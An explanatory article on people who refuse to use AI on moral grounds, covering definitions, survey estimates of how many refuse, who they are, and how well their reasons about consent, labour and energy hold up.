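# People who refuse AI on principle, and their influence on AI safety politics

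## What does it mean to refuse AI on principle?

Some people and institutions that could use artificial intelligence (AI) tools, such as chatbots and image generators, choose not to because they think it would be wrong. They include artists, volunteer programmers, academics, students and office workers. Their refusal became visible after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It now also affects AI politics, because refusers sometimes ally with people who want governments to limit dangerous AI and sometimes compete with them for attention.

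People refuse AI for different reasons. In the BBC's *The people refusing to use AI*, Sabine Zetteler, who runs a London communications agency with about ten staff, asks what the point would be of sending out text that nobody there wrote, or of making "a bit more money by sacking my administrator who has four kids". Florence Achery, who owns a yoga retreat business, first objected that AI was soulless and at odds with work that depends on human contact, and later also objected to the energy data centres consume. Sierra Hansen, who works in public affairs in Seattle, worries that people who hand simple tasks to a chatbot stop solving problems for themselves.

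Running a chatbot entirely on clean power would resolve Achery's complaint about energy, but not Zetteler's objection. Hansen's objection would remain even if every AI company also paid every artist.

### Three tests

A principled refuser is a person or organization that could use AI tools but declines to, entirely or for some purposes, for moral reasons. Principled refusers are easy to confuse with non-users, a term for anyone who does not use AI tools, whatever the cause.

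Eugen Rochko, the programmer who led the social network Mastodon until 2025, easily passes all three tests. In *Objections to “AI”*, he mentions a computer science degree, a course on neural networks and some text-generating bots he built for fun, so fear of the unfamiliar doesn't explain his refusal. He sorts his objections into three groups, starting with the ethical ones, and he first charges that companies trained language models, the software behind chatbots, on stolen work.

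A pensioner who owns a smartphone and has heard of ChatGPT, but has never had a question he wanted to ask it, is a non-user rather than a principled refuser. He could use it, but he hasn't really declined it, and he has no moral reason for not using it. Researchers don't always draw the line here. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of AI use in Italy, counts people as "deliberate non-users" if they stay away from chatbots by preference or because they see no use in them. The pensioner would fit this much broader category, which doesn't require a moral reason.

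An illustrator who rejects image generators but uses software to transcribe her interviews is harder to classify. She refuses AI on principle for some purposes, and whether her position is consistent depends on her reason. If she objects that image generators copy other illustrators' pictures without consent, her objection may not apply to the transcription software. But if she objects to the electricity AI uses, she needs to explain why transcription is different.

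A selective boycott means leaving one company's AI product over its conduct. A customer who cancels ChatGPT because of something OpenAI did and signs up with a rival may be acting from conscience, but he still uses AI for everything he used it for before. Abstention means giving up AI tools, whoever makes them. *Non-user* (Sweidan and Ejercito, 2022) describes organised boycotts as a collective form of voluntary non-use, and points out that people who leave one company may go straight to its competitor. News coverage tends to treat the two as the same. Euronews (2026) listed QuitGPT, the campaign to leave ChatGPT, among new "anti-AI movements", although a person can join it without giving up AI.

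The third test is the hardest to apply because people can have several motives at once. Some refusers separate their ethical reasons from their other reasons. ACCU's *Why I Don’t Use AI*, an article from a programmers' association, deals mainly with ethical reasons and lists the practical ones separately. The blog post *Note on “AI”* puts its author's ethical objections to writing with AI under their own heading, apart from his wish to sound like himself. In other cases the motive is unclear. UK adults who limit their AI use most often cite data privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), and that could mean a principled objection to surveillance or simple caution about their bank details.

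A rough test is whether the person would still decline if using the tool were plainly in their own interest. Zetteler seems to pass. She accepts that AI might save her money, and compares her choice to sending staff to Milan by train when a budget flight would cost less. Hansen's case is less clear. She wants to keep her wits sharp, which is self-interest, but she also describes critical thinking as a human being's job, which sounds more like a duty.

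### The "AI vegan" label

People who abstain from AI have been nicknamed "AI vegans". Georgia Tech's 2025 article *‘AI Veganism’* identifies three motives they share with vegans. Many vegans object to how farmers treat animals, and many AI abstainers object to how AI companies used writers' and artists' work without asking. Both groups also cite environmental damage. Finally, some people give up animal products for their health, and some avoid AI because they fear it harms their thinking. In a 2025 survey at Cambridge University, some students said they avoided AI because it might make them lazy.

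The comparison with vegans suggests that refusal of AI may not fade with time. In the standard account of how a technology spreads, enthusiasts adopt it first, the majority next and the hesitant last, until nearly everybody has joined in. Vegans do not follow that path, because getting used to seeing meat doesn't answer an objection to slaughter. The Georgia Tech article adds that many people who refuse AI are the kind of people who usually adopt technology early, especially college students. A company that relies on familiarity to win them over may wait a long time, but it could still win some of them by removing the cause of the objection, for instance by paying for training data.

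The comparison fails in other places. A vegan can check the ingredients on a packet, but AI is often built into products without notice. Ethical Globe's *Should we pursue AI Veganism or harness AI for animal freedom?* calls complete abstention almost impossible because AI already runs through email, advertising and much else online. The term also fits only abstainers, which excludes principled refusers like the illustrator who uses a transcription tool. Some programmers have a better reason for disliking it. Veganism breaks with a habit thousands of years old, while someone who writes her own emails is only doing what people did in 2021, and calling her a vegan makes that seem like a fad.

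Veganism can also be used to attack critics of AI. After the broadcaster Natasha Devon complained about AI on her radio show in August 2026, she received many replies, which she attributed to bots, claiming that only vegans were entitled to worry about it. Devon (2026), in *My Week*, took her title from these replies. The retort has some force against a person whose only objection is environmental, but it doesn't answer objections about surveillance or stolen work.

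### Non-use as a deliberate act

Long before chatbots, scholars of technology were arguing over the assumption that everyone eventually adopts a new technology. In *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach*, Sally Wyatt (1999) complained that policymakers and academics treated people who stayed off the internet as a problem to solve. She sorted these people by whether they had ever used the internet and whether their absence was voluntary, which gives four groups: people who never wanted it, people who never had access, people who gave it up by choice, and people who lost access. Cheaper connections and training might help those without access, but they do little for people who have considered the internet and decided against it.

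Wyatt compared not using the internet to her own decision not to drive. She had passed driving tests in two countries and could afford a car, but had never owned one. Her friends found this bizarre, and anyone looking at car ownership figures would probably assume she was poor. Her reasons, like most people's, were mixed. Not driving saved her money, time and stress, and she admitted that it also gave her "a tremendous feeling of self-righteousness".

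Ten years later Satchell and Dourish, in *Beyond The User* (2009), told designers of computer systems that they saw non-users only as customers who had not arrived yet. They listed six forms of non-use:

- lagging adoption, where people have not taken up the technology so far;
- active resistance, a considered effort to keep it out;
- disenchantment, a grudging or partial use tinged with nostalgia;
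- disenfranchisement, where poverty, disability or geography shuts people out;
- displacement, where somebody else operates the technology on a person's behalf;
- disinterest.

The pensioner belongs under disinterest, or under displacement if his granddaughter asks the chatbot for him. Principled refusers belong under active resistance, but that category also includes people who avoid a device to escape their own bad habits. Satchell and Dourish concluded that non-use is often "active, meaningful, motivated". Their argument was conceptual, with illustrations, and they made no claim about how common each form is.

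People who avoid a technology are not always protesting against it, and the early internet is an example. Kellner, Massou and Morelli (2010), in *(Re)Examining the Non-Use of ICT*, accept that staying offline is sometimes a principled stand, but they also cite a 2009 American survey in which half of the people who did not use the internet gave lack of interest as their main reason.

The closest precedent for today's refusers is probably the people who refused to join Facebook or left it. For *Media refusal and conspicuous non-consumption* (2012), Laura Portwood-Stacer interviewed 20 of them and analysed about 100 articles and web pages on the subject. She treated their abstention as a performance, a form of resistance that depends on other people noticing. That visibility also lets onlookers dismiss refusers as trying to look superior. Portwood-Stacer warned that quitting is an individual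 strategy, which can leave the platform and its treatment of everyone else unchanged. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) or take their pictures off searchable sites, is more hopeful. It argues that non-use can give individuals back some control and contribute to collective resistance.

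### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this disagreement come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm or an organisation gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is quick and needs no argument, but a company that loses a customer may never learn why. Hirschman also warned that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses the complaints that might have forced it to improve.

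Abstention and selective boycott are both forms of exit, but abstainers leave the whole AI industry rather than particular companies. A customer who moves from ChatGPT to a rival takes a subscription from one company and gives it to another, so the firms have some reason to compete for his approval. An abstainer rewards no AI company. Her exit can shrink the market slightly, but it gives no company a reason to behave better than its rivals unless she says what would bring her back. Hirschman regarded a boycott as a hybrid of exit and voice because people who leave with a stated demand are using both.

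Many refusers speak up about their choice. *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) describes feeling pressure to try chatbots because so many peers had begun to talk about using them, and gives not wanting to add to that pressure on others as one reason for abstaining. The aim in this case is to change what seems normal, and the AI company's loss of a subscription hardly matters.

Sceptics doubt that refusal can work. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026), a blog post, calls refusing AI and urging others to refuse "righteous but ineffective", arguing that people will no more stop using AI than suddenly stop smoking. But the comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, because smoking in the United States has slowly fallen by more than half since the 1960s, partly because of taxes and public bans. The programmer Alice Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, shares many of the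 refusers' fears but argues that nobody can boycott AI out of existence. She is nearly as gloomy about regulation, so her argument offers little support to those who prefer voice to refusal.

People who could not stop using a technology have sometimes changed how it was run by appealing to lawmakers. A farmer with only one railway line within reach, for example, could not take his business elsewhere. *Why study technology non-use?*, by Baumer, Ames and colleagues, describes research by David Banks on the early railways, whose users fought together for "common carrier" laws, which require a carrier to serve all customers.

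### Two campaigning camps

Safety campaigners seek safety-focused governance, meaning laws, treaties and oversight intended mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Some would be satisfied with compulsory testing of new systems and outside inspection of the companies that build them. Others want to pause the development of more capable AI, or to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. None of these proposals requires anyone to give up today's chatbots, so a safety campaigner can use one without contradiction.

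Immediate-harms campaigners seek rules mainly against damage that AI is doing now or will do soon: job loss, copying of creative work, surveillance and pollution. Their demands on government include consent and payment when companies train AI on creative work, protection for workers and limits on new data centres. Devon worries about mass unemployment and privacy, is furious about data centres, and supports a campaign to give people legal ownership of their own voices. The camp is loose, and Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes growing grassroots movements that include scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. The camps differ in which danger they put first, but people who focus on present harms can also fear for humanity's survival. Devon opens her list by citing Bill Gates's warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

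### The limit on refusal

Many people who object to AI are not free to refuse it. "Jackie Adams", a digital marketer given a pseudonym by the BBC, resisted AI because data centres take up energy and land, and because using it seemed lazy to her. She gave in after her three colleagues adopted it and her employer told her to cut her budget, because she believed holding out would hurt her career. She has since come to think that AI improves some of her work. Commercial artists report similar pressure. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) found that employers' and clients' attitudes vary widely, but that artists who disagree with them feel pushed to use AI, and some have to use it against their wishes.

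Even a person whose employer lets her avoid AI controls only her own use. She can decline to open a chatbot and still find an AI summary at the top of her search results. Wyatt had noticed the same thing about cars. She did not drive, but she still breathed the exhaust and her bus still got stuck in traffic.

In June 2026, the polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for King's College London and a partner research programme. Seventy per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Exposure here covers more than people's own use of AI tools, and the figure reflects what they believe about it. Kate Devlin, who co-authored the survey, argues that people need to be able to choose when AI is applied to them and to opt out where it matters. Refusers cannot arrange that themselves, because it would take a decision by employers, technology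 companies or lawmakers.

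## How many people refuse AI for ethical reasons, and who are they?

There is no dependable figure for how many people refuse AI on principle. Pollsters have found that either about 4% or about 32% of American adults avoid chatbots at least partly because of the environment, depending on how they asked. The large polls mostly count non-users. Some count people who limit their use, and only a few mention ethics.

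### Counting non-users

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and found that 51% never used chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don’t people use chatbots?*). Of these non-users, 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and 40% were "not at all" likely to. Only 5% thought it very likely. About a third of all US adults therefore don't use a chatbot and don't expect to soon.

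Some of that third refuse on principle, but the survey can't show how many, because none of the five reasons Pew offered non-users was a general ethical objection. A novelist who stays away because she believes AI companies stole her books, for example, could not have selected that reason. Sixty per cent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% worried about what would happen to their personal information, 45% didn't trust chatbots to be accurate, 29% didn't know how to use them, and 3% feared that others would judge them.

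Many of Pew's non-users also never had to decide whether to use a chatbot. The survey's main report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 13% of adults had heard nothing at all about chatbots. If nearly all of them are non-users, as seems likely, they make up about a quarter of the 51%. People who don't use chatbots may still use AI in other forms. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least one adult in ten reads them but never uses a chatbot.

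Surveys differ on how many people don't use AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March, asking whether they had used AI tools for any of eight activities, from research to companionship. Twenty-seven per cent said they had never used AI tools, about half of Pew's figure from a month earlier. The question covers more than chatbots, and it counts someone who tried an image generator once in 2023 as a user. Respondents also had to volunteer "never", because it wasn't among the options read out.

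A much larger British survey, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), collected usable answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. Fifty-nine per cent had used generative AI in the previous three months, which leaves about four in ten who had not or weren't sure. Some of these people had little opportunity to refuse it, since 5% of adults had not used the internet at all during those three months.

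The Italian study *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* tried to separate people who chose not to use chatbots from those who lacked the knowledge to use them. Of its 373 non-users, 222 were deliberate non-users, and 151 didn't know chatbots existed or couldn't use them. Most of the 151 wanted help understanding and using the tools. Among the deliberate non-users, 32% had no interest in ever using one.

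Surveys that recruit paid volunteers online tend to miss refusers, because people who have little to do with computers, or who dislike where computing is going, probably don't sign up. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited 960 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and only 63 of them (6.5%) were non-users.

### Ethical objections at work

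Gallup, another American polling organisation, did ask about ethics in a February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the answers of those whose employers make AI tools available. In this group, 43% of employees who never used the tools and 25% of those who used them infrequently said they were ethically opposed to using AI.

These non-users fit the definition of a principled refuser better than Pew's do, because lack of access can't explain why they don't use AI. But they could give more than one reason. Forty-six per cent preferred to keep working as they do now, 43% had concerns about data privacy, security and compliance, and 39% didn't believe AI could help with their work. An employee who thinks AI is both wrong and useless for her job is counted in two of these figures, and they don't show whether either reason alone would stop her from using it.

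Non-users cite ethical opposition more often than infrequent users do, by 18 percentage points. The two groups differ by a similar amount on usefulness (17 points), but by less on habit (10) and privacy (5). This is some evidence that people don't choose "ethically opposed" only because it sounds better than saying they can't be bothered, since infrequent users would then have chosen it nearly as often. Ethical opposition does seem to go with not using AI at all, but the survey can't show which comes first. People who never found a use for AI may find it easier to object, because they give up nothing by doing so.

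The 25% of infrequent users who object are harder to interpret. Some may refuse AI only for certain purposes. Others may have given in after their colleagues adopted AI, as the marketer "Jackie Adams" did.

The 43% is a share of employees who have AI at work and never use it, not of all workers. Converting it to a share of the workforce requires knowing how large that group is. If the group were a fifth of the workforce, ethically opposed non-users would be about 9% of all workers, and if it were a tenth, about 4%. Fortune (2026) reported from the same study that about half of US employees use AI once a year or not at all, but that half includes people whose employers don't provide it.

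### People who limit their use

In the June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults in Britain for King's College London, 42% said they deliberately limit how much they use AI. This is a much looser test than refusal, because the 42% would include someone who consults a chatbot every morning but won't let it write her letters, as well as someone who has never used one on principle.

In the British survey, the most common reason was privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference to keep working the current way (22%). If the list included an ethical objection, at most 22% chose it. The reasons closely resemble Gallup's, but among non-users in Gallup's survey, ethical opposition was within three percentage points of the preference to keep working the current way. The British question went to a broader group, many of whom use AI and don't object to it as such.

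*The Imminent Burst*, an article in the King's student newspaper Roar News, adds that people commonly reject AI because it doesn't work the way they would like or because they lack the skill to write good prompts, not as a direct political act. King's College London's own summary rules out lack of skill, so the two accounts conflict on that point. Neither supports treating the 42% as a protest movement. One respondent objected to AI but still used it, writing, "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn’t a thing".

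In a survey by the data company Statista, 25% of American respondents said they avoided AI wherever they could, and 18% said they used it but felt bad about it. Avoiding AI wherever possible sounds much closer to abstaining than limiting its use does, but the avoiders may include people who distrust AI's answers or just find it annoying.

### Why the wording decides the answer

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a small survey by Inflection AI, itself an AI company, described in *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026). Roughly 100 US adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week explained why. They first wrote in their own words whether that week had been an exception, a deliberate decision or just a matter of not having tried one. On a later screen, they ticked all the reasons that applied from a list of 25.

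When people gave reasons in their own words, most said they had no use for a chatbot. One wrote that traditional Google searches met most of their needs. About 7% mentioned the environment. When given a checklist, 62% ticked the environment, more than any other reason. The next most common reason was that AI is overhyped and distracts from real human connection, followed by distrust of AI companies and what they do with people's data. Half ticked data and privacy, which almost nobody had mentioned unprompted. People ticked 6.2 reasons on average.

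The sample is very small, and Kaye puts its margin of error at close to 10 percentage points, but the gap between 7% and 62% is far larger than that. The same people answered both questions, so a difference between two groups of respondents can't explain the gap. They also wrote their answers before seeing the list, so the list couldn't have influenced what they wrote.

The meaning of the gap is less certain. Kaye argues that the checklist measures what people will agree with more than what influenced their behaviour last week, and that citing the environment has become an acceptable way to express a vaguer distrust of AI companies. That reading is convenient for a new AI company, which might hope to win trust more easily than it could stop using electricity. Kaye doesn't draw that conclusion, and warns against treating principled objections as "messaging targets" or trying to convince people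 of a need they don't have.

There are more ordinary explanations. People often recognise a reason they wouldn't have recalled on their own, and few bother to write out their full views in a text box. The open question also asked about a single week, which makes a practical answer more likely. A vegetarian asked why he ate no beef last week might well say he had plenty of other food. So the 7% probably misses some people with a real objection, while the 62% includes many who have never given anything up because of theirs.

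Some scientists cite the environment as a reason not to adopt AI tools even when they aren't choosing from a list. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave, in their own words, for not adopting these tools. The environment came up 25 times, slightly ahead of general ethical concerns about AI companies and their practices, with 24. The count includes only respondents who gave an ethical reason, so it can't show how common such reasons are among scientists.

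The same study shows how loosely people use the word "ethical". Its ethical reasons include 13 expressions of general mistrust in AI systems, such as that machine learning "has serious limitations", and five concerns about bad code. Gallup's "ethically opposed" may well cover similar complaints, and its 43% also comes from a prompted question. A Brigham Young University study produced a different ranking, in which the top reasons for not using generative AI were safety, ethics and unreliability, according to BYU. Taken alone, that study would suggest that most non-users have moral or practical objections, while the answers to Inflection's open question would suggest that hardly any do.

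### A rough estimate

Inflection's two results and Pew's count of non-users give a rough range for how many non-users would cite the environment. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, and Pew found that 51% of them never use chatbots. If 7% of these non-users would mention the environment unprompted, that is about 4% of all adults (0.51 × 0.07), or about 10 million people. If 62% would tick it on a list, that is about 32% of all adults (0.51 × 0.62), or about 85 million people.

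The calculation treats two different groups as the same. Inflection's respondents had not used a chatbot in the past week, and about one in ten volunteered that they do use them occasionally, while Pew's respondents never use one. People who never use chatbots might object more often than Inflection's respondents did. Using Quinnipiac's 27% as the base instead of Pew's 51% also lowers the range to between 2% and 17%.

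The estimate also covers only one reason. Neither figure includes artists who object solely to the copying of their work, or people whose only concern is jobs. Counting every ethical reason would raise both ends of the range, but the percentages for each reason can't be added together, because one person may have several. The estimate also leaves out people who refuse AI for some purposes and use it for others, because both surveys were designed to find people who don't use chatbots.

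The number of people who avoid AI mainly on principle, and would still avoid it if it became useful to them, is probably nearer the bottom of the range than the top. When Inflection's respondents answered in their own words, lack of need was by far the most common reason. Pew didn't offer that reason, but the major reason its non-users chose most often was lack of interest, which isn't a moral objection either. The higher figure is better understood as the number of non-users who sympathise with an environmental objection when a survey presents it to them.

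### Young people

Older people are much less likely to use AI than younger people. In Pew's survey, 77% of those aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. DSIT found that only 8% of people in Britain aged 85 and over had used generative AI in the previous three months. According to YPulse's *Even though Gen Z is most worried about AI, they’ve used chatbots* (2026), 87% of people aged 13 to 24 use AI at least occasionally, and 30% of teenagers use it daily.

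Yet young adults are more likely to expect harm from AI. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of adults under 30 thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, against 35% of those 65 and over. The older group was not much more hopeful, but many more of them were unsure.

King's College London found a similar pattern in Britain. Generation Z, roughly people born from 1997 onwards, are more likely than millennials or baby boomers to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Generation Z are overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use it. People who have never used a chatbot have no use to cut back on, while regular users have many chances to limit theirs, as when a student decides that it shouldn't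 write her essay.

Gallup also surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. The Star's *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn’t feel great about it* (2026) reports that the share who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27% to 18% in a year. According to Gizmodo, 60% of those who didn't use AI were anxious about it and 2% were hopeful, compared with 28% and 38% of daily users. Anxiety may keep some young people from using AI, but using it may also make people less anxious, so the comparison doesn't show that anxiety causes refusal.

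In *3 reasons kids hate AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes "millions and millions" of teenagers who refuse AI because they want to do their own thinking, but cites no count of them. The article summarises press interviews in which teenage refusers complained that AI devalues art, makes people lazy, harms the environment and is fake. Its strongest figures come from a survey of more than 5,000 consumers by the market research firm Numerator. Among Generation Z non-users, 57% were not open to adopting AI, compared with 32% of baby boomer non-users.

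Lichtenberg concludes that older Americans are more open to AI than young ones, but the comparison covers only non-users, who are much rarer among the young. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16% of Generation Z adults and 39% of baby boomers had never used AI tools. Multiplying by Numerator's percentages gives about 9% of Generation Z and 12% of baby boomers who have never used AI and don't want to. The surveys differ, so the small gap means little, but there is no sign that determined non-use is more common among the young. Young non-users are just more likely than older ones to have decided against AI, perhaps because they have had plenty of opportunities to start.

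The age gap in worry about AI may also be shrinking. The Pew Research Center surveyed another 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 and found that young adults were about as concerned about AI as people in their thirties and forties and people 65 and over. About half or more of every age group were more concerned than excited.

### Income, sex and politics

Quinnipiac asked about both use of AI and concern about it, and found that the people who stay away from AI are mostly not the ones who worry about it most.

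| Group | Never used AI tools | Very concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 27% | 38% |
| Republicans | 34% | 28% |
| Democrats | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 23% | 42% |
| Men | 26% | 32% |
| Women | 28% | 44% |
| Four-year college degree | 16% | 39% |
| No four-year degree | 33% | 38% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 38% | 40% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 7% | 31% |

People in the poorest households are more than five times as likely as those in the richest never to have used AI, but only somewhat more likely to be very concerned about it. Non-use is twice as common among people without degrees as among those with them, though the two groups are about equally worried. If principle were the main cause of non-use, the groups that use AI least should also be the most concerned. Jobs, schooling and contact with computers probably explain more of the non-use than principle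 does.

Party shows the clearest contrast, with Republicans more likely than Democrats never to have used AI but much less likely to be very concerned about it. Pew, which grouped independents with the party they lean towards, found almost no difference in chatbot use between Republicans (49%) and Democrats (50%). Principled refusers may therefore lean Democratic even though non-users as a whole do not. This is a guess, because neither survey asked non-users of each party whether they had an ethical reason for not using AI.

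The same reasoning suggests that women are more likely than men to refuse on principle. In the US, 33% of women expect AI to affect them personally for the worse, about twice the share who expect it to benefit them, while men are about evenly split. American men and women now use chatbots at similar rates (50% and 47%), after an 11-point gap in 2024, though men are more likely to use them daily. The gap in use is larger in Italy, where *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* found that a woman's odds of using a chatbot were about 0.4 times those of a man, after allowing for age and region.

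National polls are often too small to describe minorities well, and some minorities may be especially critical of AI. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* cites earlier research showing that transgender, non-binary and disabled people in the United States view AI much more negatively than members of dominant social groups. The people who answered its own recruitment surveys were so negative that the researchers decided to study why. English-speaking Asian Americans are more positive. Seventy per cent of them use chatbots, and they are the only racial or ethnic group in Pew's survey in which more people expect AI to help them personally than to harm them.

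### Occupations

Office workers have more opportunities to use AI, and so to refuse it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of white-collar workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. A roofer who doesn't use a chatbot at work may simply have no use for one. Kemp also found that, where employers provide AI, 67% of leaders used it at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who manage nobody. Kemp attributes this gap partly to the desk work that leaders do, so it is weak evidence that junior staff object more.

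In the book trade, the Book Industry Study Group found that 31% of individuals were ethically opposed to the use of AI, and 33% were not interested in using it to support their work. The 31% is a share of users and non-users together, unlike Gallup's 43%, which covers only non-users, so it suggests that opposition is widespread in publishing. Some of these opponents may still use AI. Among organisations, 34% were not using it in any area of their work. Visual artists have similar grounds for complaint, since companies trained AI on their work as well.

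People with technical knowledge can still refuse AI, as Rochko's case showed, but non-users generally have less of it. Among the Prolific participants, 19% of non-users had a technical background, compared with 29% of users. There were only 63 non-users, so the difference is only suggestive. Programmers who publish careful arguments against AI are easy to find online, and they may give a misleading picture of people who don't use it.

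### Are refusers holding out?

More people are using AI even as opinion of it gets worse. Pew found that chatbot use among American adults rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The 2024 question asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which should have counted at least as many people as the 2026 question, so the change of wording probably doesn't explain the rise. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who had never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. King's College London found that the share of people in Britain who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

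These comparisons are between whole populations in different years, so they don't show how particular people changed. Pew surveys a standing panel, which could in principle show who started using chatbots and who gave them up, but its published trends are totals for each year. A total could stay steady while thousands of people quit and thousands of others start. The number of non-users could have fallen because only uninterested people started using AI while refusers held firm, or because many refusers gave in. An employee who opposed AI in 2024 and started using it in 2026 to keep her job would be counted as one more user.

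## What moral reasons do refusers give, and how strong are they?

The moral case for refusing AI is strongest where AI companies have wronged particular people, such as the writers whose books they copied without asking, and weakest where it depends on the electricity that one person's questions use. Few refusers rely on a single reason. *The case against generative AI* (Lyman, 2026) gives more than 50, under headings such as "I care about the truth" and "I care about the economy".

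Such a long list of objections is hard to answer, but the objections support different conclusions. A company's bad conduct is a reason to stop using its products, and the energy used to generate AI video is a reason to stop making AI videos, but neither is a reason to give up every AI tool.

### Work taken without consent

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of which they took from websites and books without asking. Rochko argues that people post their work online to be seen, to get feedback and to add to common knowledge, and that hardly any of them expected a company to copy it in bulk to replace them. Publishing work for people to read doesn't imply consent to that use. The website *Why No AI?* calls the practice theft, and cites a September 2026 TechCrunch report that a Microsoft executive had called it the largest theft of labour in human history.

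Defenders reply that learning from a book isn't stealing it. Novelists read hundreds of novels before they write their own, and owe those writers nothing beyond the price of the books. American law partly supports this. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled on a case that the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against the AI company Anthropic. He found that training a model on books could be fair use, which needs no permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies.

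Comparing AI training to human reading ignores scale. Somebody who learns from a thousand novels becomes one more novelist, while a company that copies millions of books can sell a substitute for their authors' work to everyone at once. The objection to training without consent therefore has some merit even where the copying was legal. But it only concerns how companies got the text. If a company paid for all its training text and had the authors' agreement, a refuser who cares only about consent would have no reason to avoid its model.

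### Harm to workers

AI companies rely on low-paid workers to prepare their data. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. This is a good reason to demand better pay and conditions, but a weaker reason to refuse to use AI, because a successful boycott could leave the same workers without jobs.

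Refusers also worry about the people AI may replace. The strength of this objection depends on who is refusing. A man who declines to ask a chatbot for a soup recipe protects nobody's job, but Sabine Zetteler keeps a particular person in work when she declines to replace her administrator with software.

The usual reply to worries about job losses is that labour-saving machines have made most people richer over time. Those long-run gains don't help an administrator who loses her job this year. Rochko also doubts that the gains from AI will spread, because he expects income and power to move to the few billionaires who own the technology. Taxes and labour law could change who gains in a way that private abstention can't.

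### Energy and water

A watt-hour (Wh) is the electricity a 10-watt bulb uses in six minutes. Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates, adjusted them to cover the same equipment where possible, and took a typical value for each task.

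| Task | Typical estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Answer from a "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task handed to an AI agent, which works through many steps alone | 150 | 60–290 |

The figure for agents is the least reliable because it comes from one analyst's own usage logs. The figure for short answers is much more reliable, since five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

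Someone who asks a chatbot 20 short questions a day uses about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Generating that on an average grid emits roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide, about as much as a typical American petrol car emits in two or three miles. Even the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, in *Fun with numbers*, accepts that asking a chatbot a question takes little energy, and his concern is about AI agents instead. ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) warned readers that every online query adds to their environmental footprint, which is true, but it left out how little a text query adds.

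Data centres use a large amount of electricity in total. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. In April 2026 the agency expected the total to reach 950 TWh by 2030, about 3% of world demand, and it raised that forecast to 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook* that November. The projected share is larger in the United States. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* cites credible estimates that AI data centres will use around 12% of the country's electricity by 2030.

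Both sets of figures can be right because short chat answers use very little of data centres' electricity. The IEA calculates that running every conventional web search as a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Most of the electricity goes to other things, including training, agents, video and computing unrelated to AI.

Bahi cites a forecast that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers using 31% of it, or about 175 TWh. Divided among a billion users, that is roughly 175 kWh each for the year, around 70 times what 20 short questions a day would need. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to use a chatbot, depending on whether they start from AI's total energy use or from the energy used by a single query.

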